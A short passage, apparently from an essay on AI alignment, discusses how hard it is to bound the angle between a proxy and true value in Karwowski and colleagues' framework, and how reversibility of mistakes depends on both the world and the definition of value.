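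A bound on the angle is the hardest of these assumptions to justify. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but accurate method, such as expert judgment. But no expert can report the eventual output of an unfinished idealized procedure.

Whether a system can undo its mistakes depends mostly on the world, so engineers can often test this without knowing the true values. For example, they can check that a machine shuts down or that a dam can be removed. But what counts as undoing a mistake also depends on the definition of value. A forest may grow back in two hundred years, but the idealized definition may still count the death of every animal in the original forest as a loss.
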